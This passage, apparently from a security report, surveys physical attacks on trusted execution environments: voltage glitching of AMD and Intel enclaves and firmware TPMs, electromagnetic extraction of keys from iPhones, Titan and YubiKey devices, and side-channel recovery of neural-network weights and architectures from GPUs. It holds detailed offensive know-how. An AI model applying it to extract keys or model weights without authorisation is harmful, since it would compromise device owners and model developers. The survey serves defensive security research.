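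*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the root VCEK seed on Epyc Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server generation, so glitching is no longer the only reported way to obtain this secret. Where the software attack works, an attacker can forge a report without paying for glitching equipment.

### AMD's reply

AMD acknowledged the findings when the team disclosed them but gave no official statement for the paper. Its comments to the press focused on physical access. Techzine's *AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization is not so secure after all* reports that a spokesperson told The Register the attack could not be carried out remotely. TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely* reports that AMD saw few real-world implications for the same reason.

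Buhren replied that the attacker needs access to an Epyc processor, which can be bought for the purpose, but not to the one running the victim's virtual machine. AMD's objection applies to decrypting memory on the spot, but not to attacks that use extracted keys, because the attacker can do the physical work anywhere before approaching the victim.

In March 2022, AMD declined to tell TechRadar whether an attacker could exploit the weakness remotely or whether future Epyc generations would fix it. TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* describes the effect on one potential customer, Atul Payapilly, whose company Verifiably uses TEEs to prove the integrity of code. He concluded that Verifiably could not rely on SEV as planned and proposed that cloud providers keep a list of their own processors' keys. Buhren confirmed that such a list would work against remote use of a stolen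 key but noted that customers would have to trust the provider's list, which reintroduces some of the trust that a TEE is meant to remove.

### Attacks on Intel SGX

The first glitching attacks on Intel's TEE, SGX, were software attacks. They used the operating system's control over the supply voltage, so they fell within SGX's threat model.

Plundervolt, by Murdock and colleagues, briefly lowered the voltage while an enclave was computing. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) reports that the resulting faults let the attackers reconstruct complete encryption keys with negligible computing effort. The attack needed administrator privileges but no special equipment.

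*V0LTpwn* (2019) independently reached a similar result. It altered the output of computations inside enclaves on several Intel processor designs, despite the processors' built-in error detection and correction. The researchers made faults more likely by searching for vulnerable clock frequencies and instruction patterns, and by keeping the neighbouring logical core busy, which raised the temperature and increased competition for shared resources. Intel confirmed the findings and assigned the problem a vulnerability identifier.

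Intel responded by blocking software access to the voltage interface. VoltPillager, an attack by Zitai Chen and colleagues, got around this with hardware. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* describes how the attacker connects wires to the link between the processor and the voltage regulator and sends commands directly. This attack could time a voltage drop more precisely than software could, but it required opening the machine. TechSpot reports that Intel decided not to mitigate VoltPillager because hardware attacks lie outside the SGX threat model.

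*PMFault* (2023) showed that, on server boards, an attacker could reach the same regulator through software. Many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. An attacker with administrator privileges on the main processor could exploit flaws in this controller to take control of the regulator without physical access to the server. Blocking the main processor's own voltage interface does not stop such an attack, because the commands come from the management controller.

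The test program calculated RSA signatures inside an SGX enclave while the attack gradually lowered the voltage until a fault occurred. A useful fault took nine minutes on average. An attacker can calculate the private key from one such faulty signature. The same control over the regulator lets the attacker raise the voltage enough to destroy the processor.

These SGX attacks disturb the program inside the enclave, so their results depend on what that program computes. A private key recovered from an RSA test program is that program's own key, and the attacker cannot use it to sign Intel attestation reports. To get another enclave's secrets, the attacker would need a fault that works against that enclave's code, so each target costs more to attack than it would with a stolen AMD endorsement key.

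### faulTPM

In its slides on the 2021 attack, the team suggested that AMD's firmware TPM was probably vulnerable too, though it had not tested this. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores keys, such as those for disk encryption, and releases them only if the computer has started correctly. AMD's version is a program on the Secure Processor, so an attacker who controls that processor can undermine it.

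*faulTPM* (2023) confirmed the suspicion. Buhren, Jacob and Seifert, three of the four researchers behind the 2021 attack, carried out the new attack with Christian Werling. They used a voltage glitch to extract a secret unique to the chip and derived from it the keys that protect the TPM's data. That data is stored on the same flash chip as the computer's BIOS, so they could read it from there and decrypt it. This exposed the TPM's complete internal state, whereas earlier attacks on separate TPM chips had intercepted keys travelling between the chip and the processor.

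The team used the attack to defeat disk encryption that relied only on the TPM, as Microsoft's BitLocker does by default. Users can add a PIN, but an attacker who has the TPM's contents can brute-force short numerical PINs. A long passphrase is much harder to guess.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit* reports that the attack requires about $200 of equipment and several hours of physical access. Researchers demonstrated it on a Lenovo laptop, and it affects Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. After the first extraction, attacking the same computer again is simpler, because the attacker already has the processor's secret and only needs to reread the flash chip.

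AMD told Tom's Hardware that physical attacks are "typically outside the scope of processor architecture security mitigations" and that it was developing hardware protections to limit them in future products. AMD was more forthcoming than in 2021 and 2022, but it did not name the products or the protections.

### Smaller chips and electromagnetic faults

The Tegra X2 glitch by Bittner and colleagues also targeted the root of trust. It shows that NVIDIA shipped a vulnerable root of trust in an embedded processor, but not that the company's data-centre GPUs share the weakness.

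Some manufacturers defend against glitches by checking a security setting several times. Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023), in *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, tested this defense on four chips with TrustZone-M, the version of Arm TrustZone for microcontrollers. Their system tuned several glitches one after another instead of searching for all their settings at once, which kept the search from growing exponentially. It could inject four consecutive faults, which took about a day on average. Repeated checks slow an attacker down, but the result suggests that a second or third check is not a reliable barrier.

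Electromagnetic pulses offer another way to attack the AMD Secure Processor. In *EM-Fault It Yourself*, Kühnapfel, Buhren and colleagues (2022) built an automated rig that moves a pulse coil over a desktop or server processor and records where faults occur. They showed on an AMD desktop chip that pulses could disturb the signature check on one of the first pieces of firmware the Secure Processor loads. The method does not use the voltage regulator, so protecting the regulator's commands or moving the regulator inside the chip would not stop it.

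### The attacks compared

| Attack | Target | Access | Time | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Glitch to Rule Them All* | AMD Secure Processor, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Physical, to the victim's server or to a purchased chip | Under 6 hours to a first success, then 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average | About $42 in parts | Decrypted memory, endorsement keys |
| Plundervolt | Intel SGX | Administrator privileges | – | None | Keys used inside enclaves |
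| *V0LTpwn* | Intel SGX | Administrator privileges | – | None | Altered computations inside enclaves |
| VoltPillager | Intel SGX with the software fix | Physical | – | Microcontroller wired to the motherboard | Faults and key recovery inside enclaves |
| *PMFault* | Intel SGX on servers with a vulnerable management controller | Administrator privileges | 9 minutes on average to a useful fault | None | Faulty RSA signatures, or a destroyed processor |
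| *faulTPM* | AMD firmware TPM, Zen 2 and Zen 3 | Physical | Several hours | About $200 | Complete TPM state, including disk encryption keys |
| Tegra X2 glitch | Root of trust in an NVIDIA embedded chip | Physical | – | Voltage glitching hardware | Full control at startup, firmware decryption keys |
| *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* | Four microcontrollers with TrustZone-M | Physical | About a day on average for four faults | Voltage glitching hardware | Repeated security checks defeated |
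| *EM-Fault It Yourself* | AMD Secure Processor in a desktop chip | Physical | – | Automated electromagnetic pulse rig | Faulty firmware signature check |

The times are not directly comparable because the average waits for the Epyc attack exclude the search for working settings, while the several hours for faulTPM cover the whole period of physical access. Neither figure includes the months or years of earlier research that the attacks relied on.

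### Newer server processors and GPUs

As of October 2026, no publicly known voltage glitch defeats the TEE on AMD's Zen 4 or Zen 5 server processors, on Intel's current server processors with TDX, or on data-centre GPUs such as NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell. The Berlin attack worked on every SEV generation on sale in 2021, so the lack of a published successor is weak evidence that newer chips are harder to glitch. Researchers may also have turned to other kinds of attack, and anyone who developed a working glitch for espionage would have good reason to keep it secret.

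Vulners' *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025) summarises an AMD bulletin about a glitch on the Epyc 7272, the same Zen 2 model that the Berlin team had used. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model and said that integrity checks in newer Epyc processors "may deter" such faults. This is a weaker assurance than a test result, and it does not establish how much longer an attack on those processors would take.

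A Secure Processor weakness involving physical access affects Epyc series from Zen 3 to Zen 5, according to AMD's August 2026 bulletin. AMD released firmware for it in December 2025. The bulletin does not describe the physical step, so it is not evidence of a voltage glitch. The 2021 attack exploited a key check in the read-only boot program, and firmware updates could not have corrected that check.

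The published glitching attacks on Intel processors target SGX, and none demonstrates a break of a TDX trust domain. Tom's Hardware reports that the faulTPM researchers credited Intel's Converged Security and Manageability Engine, its counterpart to the AMD Secure Processor, with preventing attacks like theirs. That engine is separate from the main cores, which run trust domains, so the researchers' judgement does not establish that those cores can withstand a glitch.

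There is even less evidence on GPUs, and the nearest published case from NVIDIA is the Tegra X2. No public test has shown whether NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have the countermeasures it reports for newer Tegra chips, or how well those countermeasures work. An attacker planning to glitch one of these GPUs would have to pay for the first search for working glitch parameters, with no published success rate or waiting time to help estimate the cost.

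## How electromagnetic emissions reveal secret keys

An electromagnetic attack is passive, so a poor recording does not crash the machine, and the attacker can keep recording until there is enough data. The effort therefore depends mainly on how many traces the attacker needs, where a trace is a recording of one run of an operation. One attack described below recovered a signing key from a smartphone with 39 traces, while another recorded 500 million to recover the hardware key of an iPhone.

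### Why the fields depend on the data

A logic gate draws a short pulse of current each time its output changes. The changing current produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in a nearby coil, and an oscilloscope can record that voltage. Kondziela (2025) explains in the NCC Group report *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that the coil senses the combined field of many conductors rather than the field of a single wire.

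A gate whose output stays the same draws much less current, so the field depends on how many bits change. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits in which they differ:

HD(a, b) = HW(a ⊕ b)

HW is the Hamming weight, the number of 1s in a value. A register that goes from 0110 to 0011 has a Hamming distance of 2, because two of its bits flip. The Hamming-distance leakage model assumes that the recorded signal at that moment is:

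signal = c + ε × HD + noise

Here c is a constant background, ε is the contribution of one flipped bit, and the noise includes everything else the chip is doing. The model is approximate because some bits drive longer wires and contribute more. The Hamming weight of the new value is a better predictor for some circuits, such as those whose wires return to zero before each value.

### Correlation power analysis on a toy cipher

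An attacker can use the signal to test guesses about the key, even though the signal does not directly show what a register contains. Correlation power analysis (CPA) tests guesses this way, using power or electromagnetic traces.

A toy example is a chip with a secret 3-bit key. The chip loads an input into a register, XORs it with the key, looks up the result in a public table and writes the answer back into the same register. The table turns the numbers 0 to 7 into 0, 1, 3, 6, 7, 4, 5 and 2, in that order. The attacker knows the inputs and has recorded one trace for each.

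The attacker predicts how many register bits would flip for each possible key. With input 3 and a guess of 5, the XOR gives 6, which the lookup table turns into 5. The register would go from 011 to 101, so the attacker predicts two flips. The table below shows invented measurements in arbitrary units, followed by the predictions for all eight guesses.

| Input | Signal | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Key 5 | Key 6 | Key 7 |
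|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Correlation** | | −0.17 | −0.52 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.52 | **0.97** | 0.52 | −0.72 |

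The last row gives Pearson's correlation coefficient ρ between each column of predictions and the signal. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the relationship between two series is to a straight line. The attacker ranks the guesses by ρ, and key 5 comes first. The values of c and ε do not affect the ranking, because correlation does not depend on offset or scale. Turning the coil over would reverse every sign, so an attacker who is unsure of its orientation ranks by absolute value, which also puts key 5 first.

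The same procedure works on AES because the attacker can guess the key one byte at a time. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes with 256 possibilities each, so the attacker tests 8,192 guesses instead of 2²⁵⁶. Guessing each byte separately requires a value inside the cipher that depends only on one unknown key byte and data the attacker knows. *Let's Take it Offline* (Lisovets, Knichel and colleagues, 2021) says that, besides recording clean traces, the difficult part is choosing that value and a leakage model that fits.

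### How many traces an attack needs

The toy signal is far clearer than a real one. A common rule of thumb for the number of traces n is:

n ≈ 28 / ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation that the correct guess would show with unlimited data. With n traces, a small correlation has a random error of about 1/√n, and the difference between two guesses' correlations has an error of about √(2/n). The correct guess beats a wrong one with 99.99% probability when ρ is about 3.72 times √(2/n). Solving for n gives 2 × 3.72² / ρ², or about 28/ρ².

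An attacker needs about 11,000 traces at a correlation of 0.05, 280,000 at 0.01 and 28 million at 0.001. The 99.99% applies to a single wrong guess, but each key byte has 255 wrong guesses, so the chance that at least one beats the correct guess is up to about 2.5%. The rule assumes that the traces line up in time, that the leakage model fits and that wrong guesses have correlations close to zero.

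Parallel activity lowers the correlation between an attacker's predictions and the measured signal. Suppose a 128-bit register changes at once, each bit flips independently with the same effect, and there is no other noise. An attacker who predicts only 8 of the bits can explain 8/128 of the signal's variance. The correlation is then √(8/128) = 0.25, and about 450 traces are enough. If 99 more registers of the same size switch at that moment with unrelated data, the correlation drops to 0.025 and the attacker needs about 45,000 traces. The number of traces needed grows in proportion to the total activity.

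A highly parallel chip is not necessarily hard to attack, though. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs tend to emit more observable signals than CPUs because they use more power. An attacker who can predict what the parallel units are doing can also include their activity in the model of the chip's emissions, as Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) did in *Kraken*, a study of attacks on neural-network weights.

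### Detecting a leak without recovering the secret

Evaluators often want to know whether a chip leaks at all before anyone designs an attack. The usual method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). The tester records one group of traces while the chip processes the same fixed input again and again, and another while it processes random inputs, with the same key throughout. For each moment in the trace, the tester calculates:

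t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The m terms are the average signals of the two groups, the s² terms are their variances, and the n terms are the numbers of traces in each group. Testers commonly treat a value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a leak.

Lisovets and colleagues write that such a difference makes it very likely that some attack can recover the secret. The attack can still need many more traces than the test, as their measurements on an iPhone 4 show. With 10 million traces, the test gave very large values, but the largest came from data moving between the main processor and the AES engine, and an attacker who supplies that data learns nothing from it. The values during the decryption itself were lower, though still high, and recovering the key took up to 300 million traces.

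TVLA needs no guess about the key and no model of the chip, so it is quick but does not identify which secret the signal depends on or how to extract it. Because t grows with the square root of the number of traces, even a tiny difference will eventually cross the threshold. A chip that stays below the threshold may still leak at another probe position, with more traces, or in some property of the signal other than its average.

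### Near field and far field

How well an attacker can measure also depends on distance. Horvath and colleagues give a standard formula for the boundary R between the near and far fields:

R = 2D² / λ

The far field begins at a distance of about 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the radiating source and λ is the wavelength. At 1 GHz the wavelength is 30 cm, so for a source 30 cm across, such as a circuit board with its cables, the far field begins at about 60 cm.

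The formula suits sources at least about as large as the wavelength. For a chip 1 cm across emitting at 1 GHz, it gives a misleading distance of less than a millimetre. The strongest part of the near field around such a small source extends to roughly λ/2π, or about 5 cm. Within that range, the magnetic field of a small current loop falls with the inverse cube of distance, whereas in the far field it falls with the inverse of distance.

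Doubling the distance in the near field can cut the signal to an eighth. If most of the noise comes from the measuring equipment, the correlation also falls to about an eighth, and the attacker needs 64 times as many traces. Attackers therefore open cases, and sometimes chip packages, to bring the probe a few millimetres closer.

### Keys inside TrustZone

The table compares four attacks on secret keys that ordinary software could not read. Two of the targets are hardware security keys, small devices that prove a user's identity at login.

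| Target | Traces | Recording time | Analysis time | Equipment | What the attackers opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES in a TrustZone TEE on a development board | 6,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Hardware key of an iPhone 4 | Up to 300 million needed, 500 million recorded | About 2 weeks | About 1 week | Laboratory oscilloscope, 40-core computer with two GPUs | The phone, but not the chip package |
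| Google Titan security key | 6,000 | About 6 hours | Less than a day | About $12,000 | The casing and the chip package |
| YubiKey 5Ci security key | 200 | About 5 minutes | About 24 hours | About €10,000, plus a €30,000 oscilloscope | The casing, but not the chip package |

TrustZone's access control does not change the current that a computation draws. TrustZone has no formal threat model, and according to Wang and Oswald, researchers usually assume an attacker who controls the normal operating system. This assumption does not cover an attacker who measures the chip's emissions with a coil held above it.

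*Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* credits Bukasa and colleagues (2017) with the first study of electromagnetic emissions from programs running in TrustZone. The survey describes a template attack, in which the attacker first records a chip's emissions as it processes known values to learn what each value looks like in a trace. The attack recovered an AES key from 150,000 traces. The survey also reports a success rate of 17.81% with several cores running in the secure world, and 38.30% with a single core in the normal world and memory management switched off. Several conditions changed between the two, so these results don't show that TrustZone caused the difference.

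A more direct comparison used a HiKey development board with an eight-core 1.2 GHz Arm processor, running Android in the normal world and the commercial Kinibi system in the secure world. The attackers needed 10,000 traces to recover an AES key from Android but only 6,000 to recover one from the TEE, so the isolation gave no protection against the attack on this board. The attack on the TEE may have needed fewer traces because fewer other programs interrupt the secure world.

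Some attacks of this kind need no probe. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes how O'Flynn and Dewar attacked TrustZone-M through a microcontroller's power consumption. Their program in the normal world triggered encryptions in the secure world while the chip's own analogue-to-digital converter measured the supply voltage.

### The hardware key of an iPhone

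Apple builds a 256-bit key into the hardware of every iPhone. Software can use this key through the phone's AES engine but cannot read it, much as the hypervisor on a server cannot read the keys of a TEE. The phone combines the key with the user's passcode to unlock stored files. An attacker therefore has to try passcodes on the phone itself, at about 80 milliseconds per guess.

Lisovets and colleagues extracted the key from an iPhone 4. A publicly known flaw in the phone's read-only boot program let them run their own code and send any data to the AES engine. They did not know how Apple had designed the engine, so they first gave it keys of their own and compared several leakage models with the traces. The best model was the Hamming distance between successive contents of a 128-bit register, assuming that the engine completes one round of AES per clock cycle.

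The team removed a metal shield but could not get the probe close to the processor, because the phone's memory sits on top of it in the same package. To find the best position, they recorded 150,000 traces at each of 625 points, almost 94 million in total. The strongest signals were at the edge of the package. The traces did not line up in time, and the team discarded about 20% of them because of noise.

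Recovering some key bytes took about 30 million traces, and others took up to 270 million. By the 28/ρ² rule, these counts correspond to correlations of about 0.001 and 0.0003. For comparison, *Systematic Literature Review of EM-SCA Attacks on Encryption* (2024) reports AES key recoveries from about 20,000 traces on a small Arduino board and 100,000 on a 50 MHz Arm microcontroller. Lisovets and colleagues suspected that either a built-in countermeasure or a weak, noisy signal caused their high trace counts, but could not tell which.

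Even so, the recording took only two weeks, averaging about 400 traces a second. At that rate, an attacker could collect the 280,000 traces needed for a correlation of 0.01 in under 12 minutes. Needing hundreds of millions of traces therefore does not by itself stop an attacker who can make the chip repeat the operation quickly and without limit. With the key, the team could search all 8-digit passcodes on two GPUs in less than 3 hours, compared with 92 days on the phone.

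The same procedure also revealed a second key, which protects the phone's startup software. All phones of the same model share this key, so extracting it from one phone reveals it for all of them. Lisovets and colleagues cite a 2015 report in The Intercept, based on the Snowden leaks, that the CIA had used electromagnetic attacks against this key as early as 2011. If the report is right, the CIA was working on the attack about ten years before researchers published one.

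Lisovets and colleagues expect the method to work on the next few iPhone models with minor changes, but they did not try it. Newer iPhones reportedly contain countermeasures against such analysis.

### Signing keys in secure elements

Keys that sign messages can leak much faster than AES keys. The Titan and the YubiKey both use ECDSA, a standard signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. For every signature, the chip picks a fresh random number k, called a nonce, and calculates:

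s = k⁻¹ (h + r·d) mod N

Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, N is a public constant, and r and s form the signature. The number r also depends on k. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula and obtain the private key:

d = r⁻¹ (k·s − h) mod N

An attacker can also recover the signing key from partial knowledge of several nonces. The mobile-device survey reports a smartphone attack that recovered an ECDSA key from 39 signatures in 102 seconds.

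**Google Titan.** *A Side Journey To Titan* (Roche, Lomné and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the secure element in Google's Titan security key. A secure element is a small chip that stores keys and is meant to protect them even if an attacker has the chip. The Titan does not let users choose or read a key, so the team first studied a programmable smartcard with a very similar chip from the same manufacturer, NXP, where they could load their own keys and check their interpretation of the traces.

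The emissions revealed some of the nonce bits that were zero. From 6,000 signatures, the team kept 156 that appeared to have at least five zero bits in a row, though 7 of these turned out to be wrong. They then applied lattice reduction, a method that can find the private key consistent with many partly known nonces, to random groups of 80 signatures. Eighty nonces with five known bits each give 400 bits of information about a 256-bit key. The team recovered the key after a few tens of attempts.

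An attacker would need the Titan for less than 10 hours, including about two hours to prepare it and one to repackage it. The team softened and cut open the plastic casing, then used acid to remove the chip's package while keeping the chip working. They did not work out how to restore the casing without the owner noticing. In slides for a talk the same year, Roche and colleagues listed a chemical laboratory, expensive measuring equipment and custom software among the requirements. The attacker would also need the victim's user name and password.

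In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) attacked the YubiKey 5Ci, whose secure element comes from Infineon, without using CPA. To calculate k⁻¹, the inverse of the nonce k, Infineon's software ran a series of divisions whose duration depended on the numbers involved, and the electromagnetic traces showed how long each step took. The software first multiplied the nonce by a random number to disguise it, but that number was short enough to find by brute force.

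Roche again used a programmable smartcard to learn which patterns corresponded to which values. Only 6 of the 200 recorded signatures fit these patterns, but any one of 5 of those was enough to recover the private key. The analysis took 24 hours, most of it spent matching patterns by hand, and Roche estimates that automation would reduce this to less than an hour. An attacker would need the YubiKey itself for less than an hour, provided they had a reliable way to open and close it. Roche thinks the €30,000 oscilloscope is unnecessary. Without it, the setup would cost about €10,000 and fit in a backpack.

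These figures leave out the research, which Roche spread over two years with long pauses. To test how much of that effort publication saves, Kondziela tried to repeat the attack in the two weeks NCC Group gave him. He recorded the signal Roche had described, using equipment partly made in NCC Group's laboratory, but ran out of time before recovering a key. That would have required a slightly cleaner signal and extensive processing. Publication therefore shortened the measurement from a research project to weeks of work, but an attacker would still have to rebuild the analysis.

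Infineon's flaw went unnoticed for about 14 years, through some 80 security evaluations at high certification levels. Infineon has since developed a fix, and YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later use different software. Roche also examined an Infineon Trusted Platform Module, whose traces contained what looked like the same calculation. Roche did not recover a key from it, and Infineon neither confirmed nor denied the problem.

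### Intel and AMD server processors

None of these attacks recovered a key from Intel SGX, Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The closest is an attack by Saab and colleagues (2016) on an Intel Core i7, a processor for personal computers. According to Lisovets and colleagues, Saab's team placed a magnetic probe near two capacitors on the motherboard and found two ways to recover AES keys from programs that used Intel's built-in AES instructions. Programs inside an SGX enclave or a TDX trust domain use the same kind of instructions on the processor's ordinary cores.

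None of these cases involves a server TEE. As with voltage glitches on newer server chips, that is only weak evidence that such processors resist the attack. Defenders and attackers therefore have no measured figures for this attack on server TEEs, and must estimate the number of traces needed from phones and security keys, which have different packages, clock speeds and amounts of parallel activity.

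Someone who buys a server processor to extract its endorsement key can remove much of the noise by leaving the other cores idle. They can also request attestation reports for as long as they like, and each report requires a signature. The key that encrypts a virtual machine's memory is harder to attack this way because the attacker has to finish recording before it changes. Intel and AMD sign their reports with ECDSA. If their signing code leaked its nonces as clearly as Infineon's did, a few hundred signatures could be enough. Otherwise, an attacker would have to find a weaker leak in the signing calculation, and the number of traces needed can't be worked out because no correlation has been published.

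## Recovering model weights from a chip's electromagnetic emissions

Correlation power analysis (CPA) can recover neural network weights as well as encryption keys. In both cases, the chip combines a secret number with one the attacker knows and stores the result in a register. But an AES-256 key is only 32 bytes long, while the largest models have up to a few trillion weights.

Researchers have recovered model weights from the electromagnetic emissions of microcontrollers and small GPUs. The largest set described below has 9,564 values, about a hundred-millionth of the number in a trillion-weight model.

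### How a running total gives away a weight

*CSI-NN* (Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek, 2019) began this line of research. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) lists *CSI-NN*'s targets as microcontrollers running at 20 and 84 MHz, with 32-bit weights. Such chips compute largely one step at a time, so they do little else while handling a particular weight.

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The chip cannot add them all at once, so it keeps a running total, or partial sum:

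s_j = s_{j−1} + w_j · x_j

Suppose the total so far is 5 and the next input is 3. If the weight is 2, the new total is 11 and the register goes from 00101 to 01011, which flips three bits. If the weight is 4, the new total is 17 and the register goes to 10001, which flips two. The attacker makes such predictions for every possible weight and many inputs, then keeps the weight whose predictions best match the traces.

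The attacker usually works through the weights in order, because each guess depends on the total so far. The layers are usually recovered in order too, because each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, which the attacker can calculate only after recovering the earlier weights. Mistakes therefore carry over into later layers.

### BarraCUDA

GPUs are harder targets because many threads run at once and their timing varies from run to run. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues attacked two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. The target network had the structure of EfficientNet, an image classifier, but random weights.

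The team first studied a board of the same type under its own control. It read the compiled program and worked out the order in which the GPU adds the products. It then varied one weight at a time and used TVLA, the leakage test described earlier, to find where and when that weight affected the emissions. For the attack itself, the team removed the board's heatsink and recorded the GPU's emissions while it processed known inputs.

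| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Values recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Recording time | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align the traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

At six minutes each, 9,564 values take about 40 days on one machine, although the work is easy to divide among many machines. The team lacked the computing resources to recover all of the full network's millions of weights, but thought a well-funded company or state could do so.

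On the Jetson Nano, the team could attack one weight at a time, with about 35,000 candidates for each. On the Orin Nano, a single instruction adds four products before storing the result, so the team would have had to guess four 8-bit weights together, from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations. It avoided this by using inputs that let only one weight affect each result, for example setting the other three inputs to zero. It could not isolate the weights in the network's second layer this way, so it recovered only those in the first layer.

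NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to the boards.

### Kraken

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked the Jetson Orin Nano again, this time while it ran a network on Tensor Cores, the GPU's specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Language models also rely on these circuits. Tensor Cores do more work in parallel than the general-purpose cores attacked in *BarraCUDA*, so a single thread's contribution is harder to detect.

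An NVIDIA GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps. The threads in a warp start together and usually store their results at about the same time. In the test network, one instruction multiplied the same weights by 16 different sets of inputs, so a guess about one weight predicts changes in 16 registers at once. *Kraken* adds these predictions together:

P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

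Here HD is the Hamming distance, and s and s′ are the partial sums before and after the instruction. If the 16 registers contribute equally and independently to the signal, predicting all of them instead of one raises the correlation by a factor of √16 = 4. By the 28/ρ² rule, the attacker then needs a sixteenth as many traces.

The target was a small image network with two layers. The first layer had 32 kernels (small grids of weights that slide across the image), each with 9 weights. The team recovered all 288 of these weights.

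The paper gives two different averages for the number of traces needed per weight, 300,000 and 100,000, and contrasts them with the millions it attributes to *BarraCUDA*. However, *BarraCUDA* reports an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same board, and a maximum of 3 million. The GPU also ran faster in the later experiment, at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. It is therefore unclear how much the new model reduced the number of traces.

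A kernel applies the same weights to many parts of an image, so each trace contains several moments that depend on the same weight. For two such moments, *Kraken* adds the predictions and combines the recorded signals, t₁ and t₂, into one value, (t₁ + t₂)². With three moments combined, the correct value of one example weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces. This was the best case shown, not an average, and *Kraken* found that probe position mattered more than the number of moments combined.

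The conditions favoured the attacker. The board's package leaves the silicon exposed, and the team used infrared images to find the GPU's processing blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. Every active block leaked weights, but a single block did not necessarily leak all of them, so recovering all of them can require measurements at several positions.

The team also chose the inputs. Each result in this network depended on four weights, and setting three of the inputs to zero left only one weight to guess. An attacker who couldn't choose the inputs would have to guess all four weights together, which is again a 32-bit search and would probably need more traces.

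### One metre from a graphics card

*Kraken* also tested whether weights leak over longer distances. The target was an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. In this test the GPU's clock acts as a radio carrier:

s(t) = A(t) cos(2πft + φ)

A GPU emits a signal at its clock frequency, and the signal's strength varies slightly with the data the GPU processes. An antenna and a radio receiver can pick up these variations without any change to the card. With the antenna 25 cm away, 300,000 traces were enough for test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), a statistical test for data leaks, to detect changes in a single weight.

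For the recovery test, the team placed the antenna 100 cm away, behind glass. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and needed only the eighth, which left 5,106 candidates. They recorded each of 4,000 different inputs 500 times, making 2 million traces. Averaging 500 recordings reduces random noise by a factor of about 22.

The team reported results for one weight in each of three matrices, and the correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth. A random ranking would put the correct value among the top twelve about once in 425 attempts, so these results are good evidence of leakage. But the attack identified only one of the three weights outright, even though the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights. Horvath and colleagues call the attack a proof of concept and say that exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

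The paper describes the test as a far-field attack because the boundary formula puts the far field only about 1 cm from a 2.5 cm chip. But that formula is unreliable for sources much smaller than the wavelength, which is about 12 cm here. The paper also notes that something other than the chip may be radiating. If the source were a whole 30 cm card, the boundary would be about 1.5 metres away, and the antenna would still be in the near field.

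### Recovering the architecture

To recover the weights, an attacker needs to know the network's architecture, meaning the type, order and size of its layers. Published models have known architectures, but if the model is secret, the attacker has to work out its architecture too.

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) used electromagnetic emissions from Google's Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator for devices outside data centres, to recover a neural network's layer types, number of nodes, size and number of filters, and the other settings that define each layer. It did not recover the weights. The researchers disclosed the vulnerability to Google, according to their university, NC State.

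*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented by Xiao, Feng and colleagues at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, describes ModelSpy, which recovers a model's architecture from several metres away. Each type of layer accesses the graphics card's memory in its own pattern, and this changes the strength of the card's radio emissions. The team trained a neural network to recognise these patterns, mostly using memory activity from cards they controlled, because software can record and label it automatically. They then used a smaller set of radio recordings to adapt the network to the emissions.

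The test covered 260 unseen architectures on five consumer cards, usually from one metre away. ModelSpy identified the layer type correctly for 97.6% of the time steps and got 94.0% of the layer settings right. The average recording lasted 0.12 seconds. In a separate test on one card, layer accuracy was 86.7% at five metres and 42.3% at seven, and the team considers the attack effective up to six metres. ModelSpy got 85.7% of the settings right through a concrete wall, compared with 88.4% without a wall.

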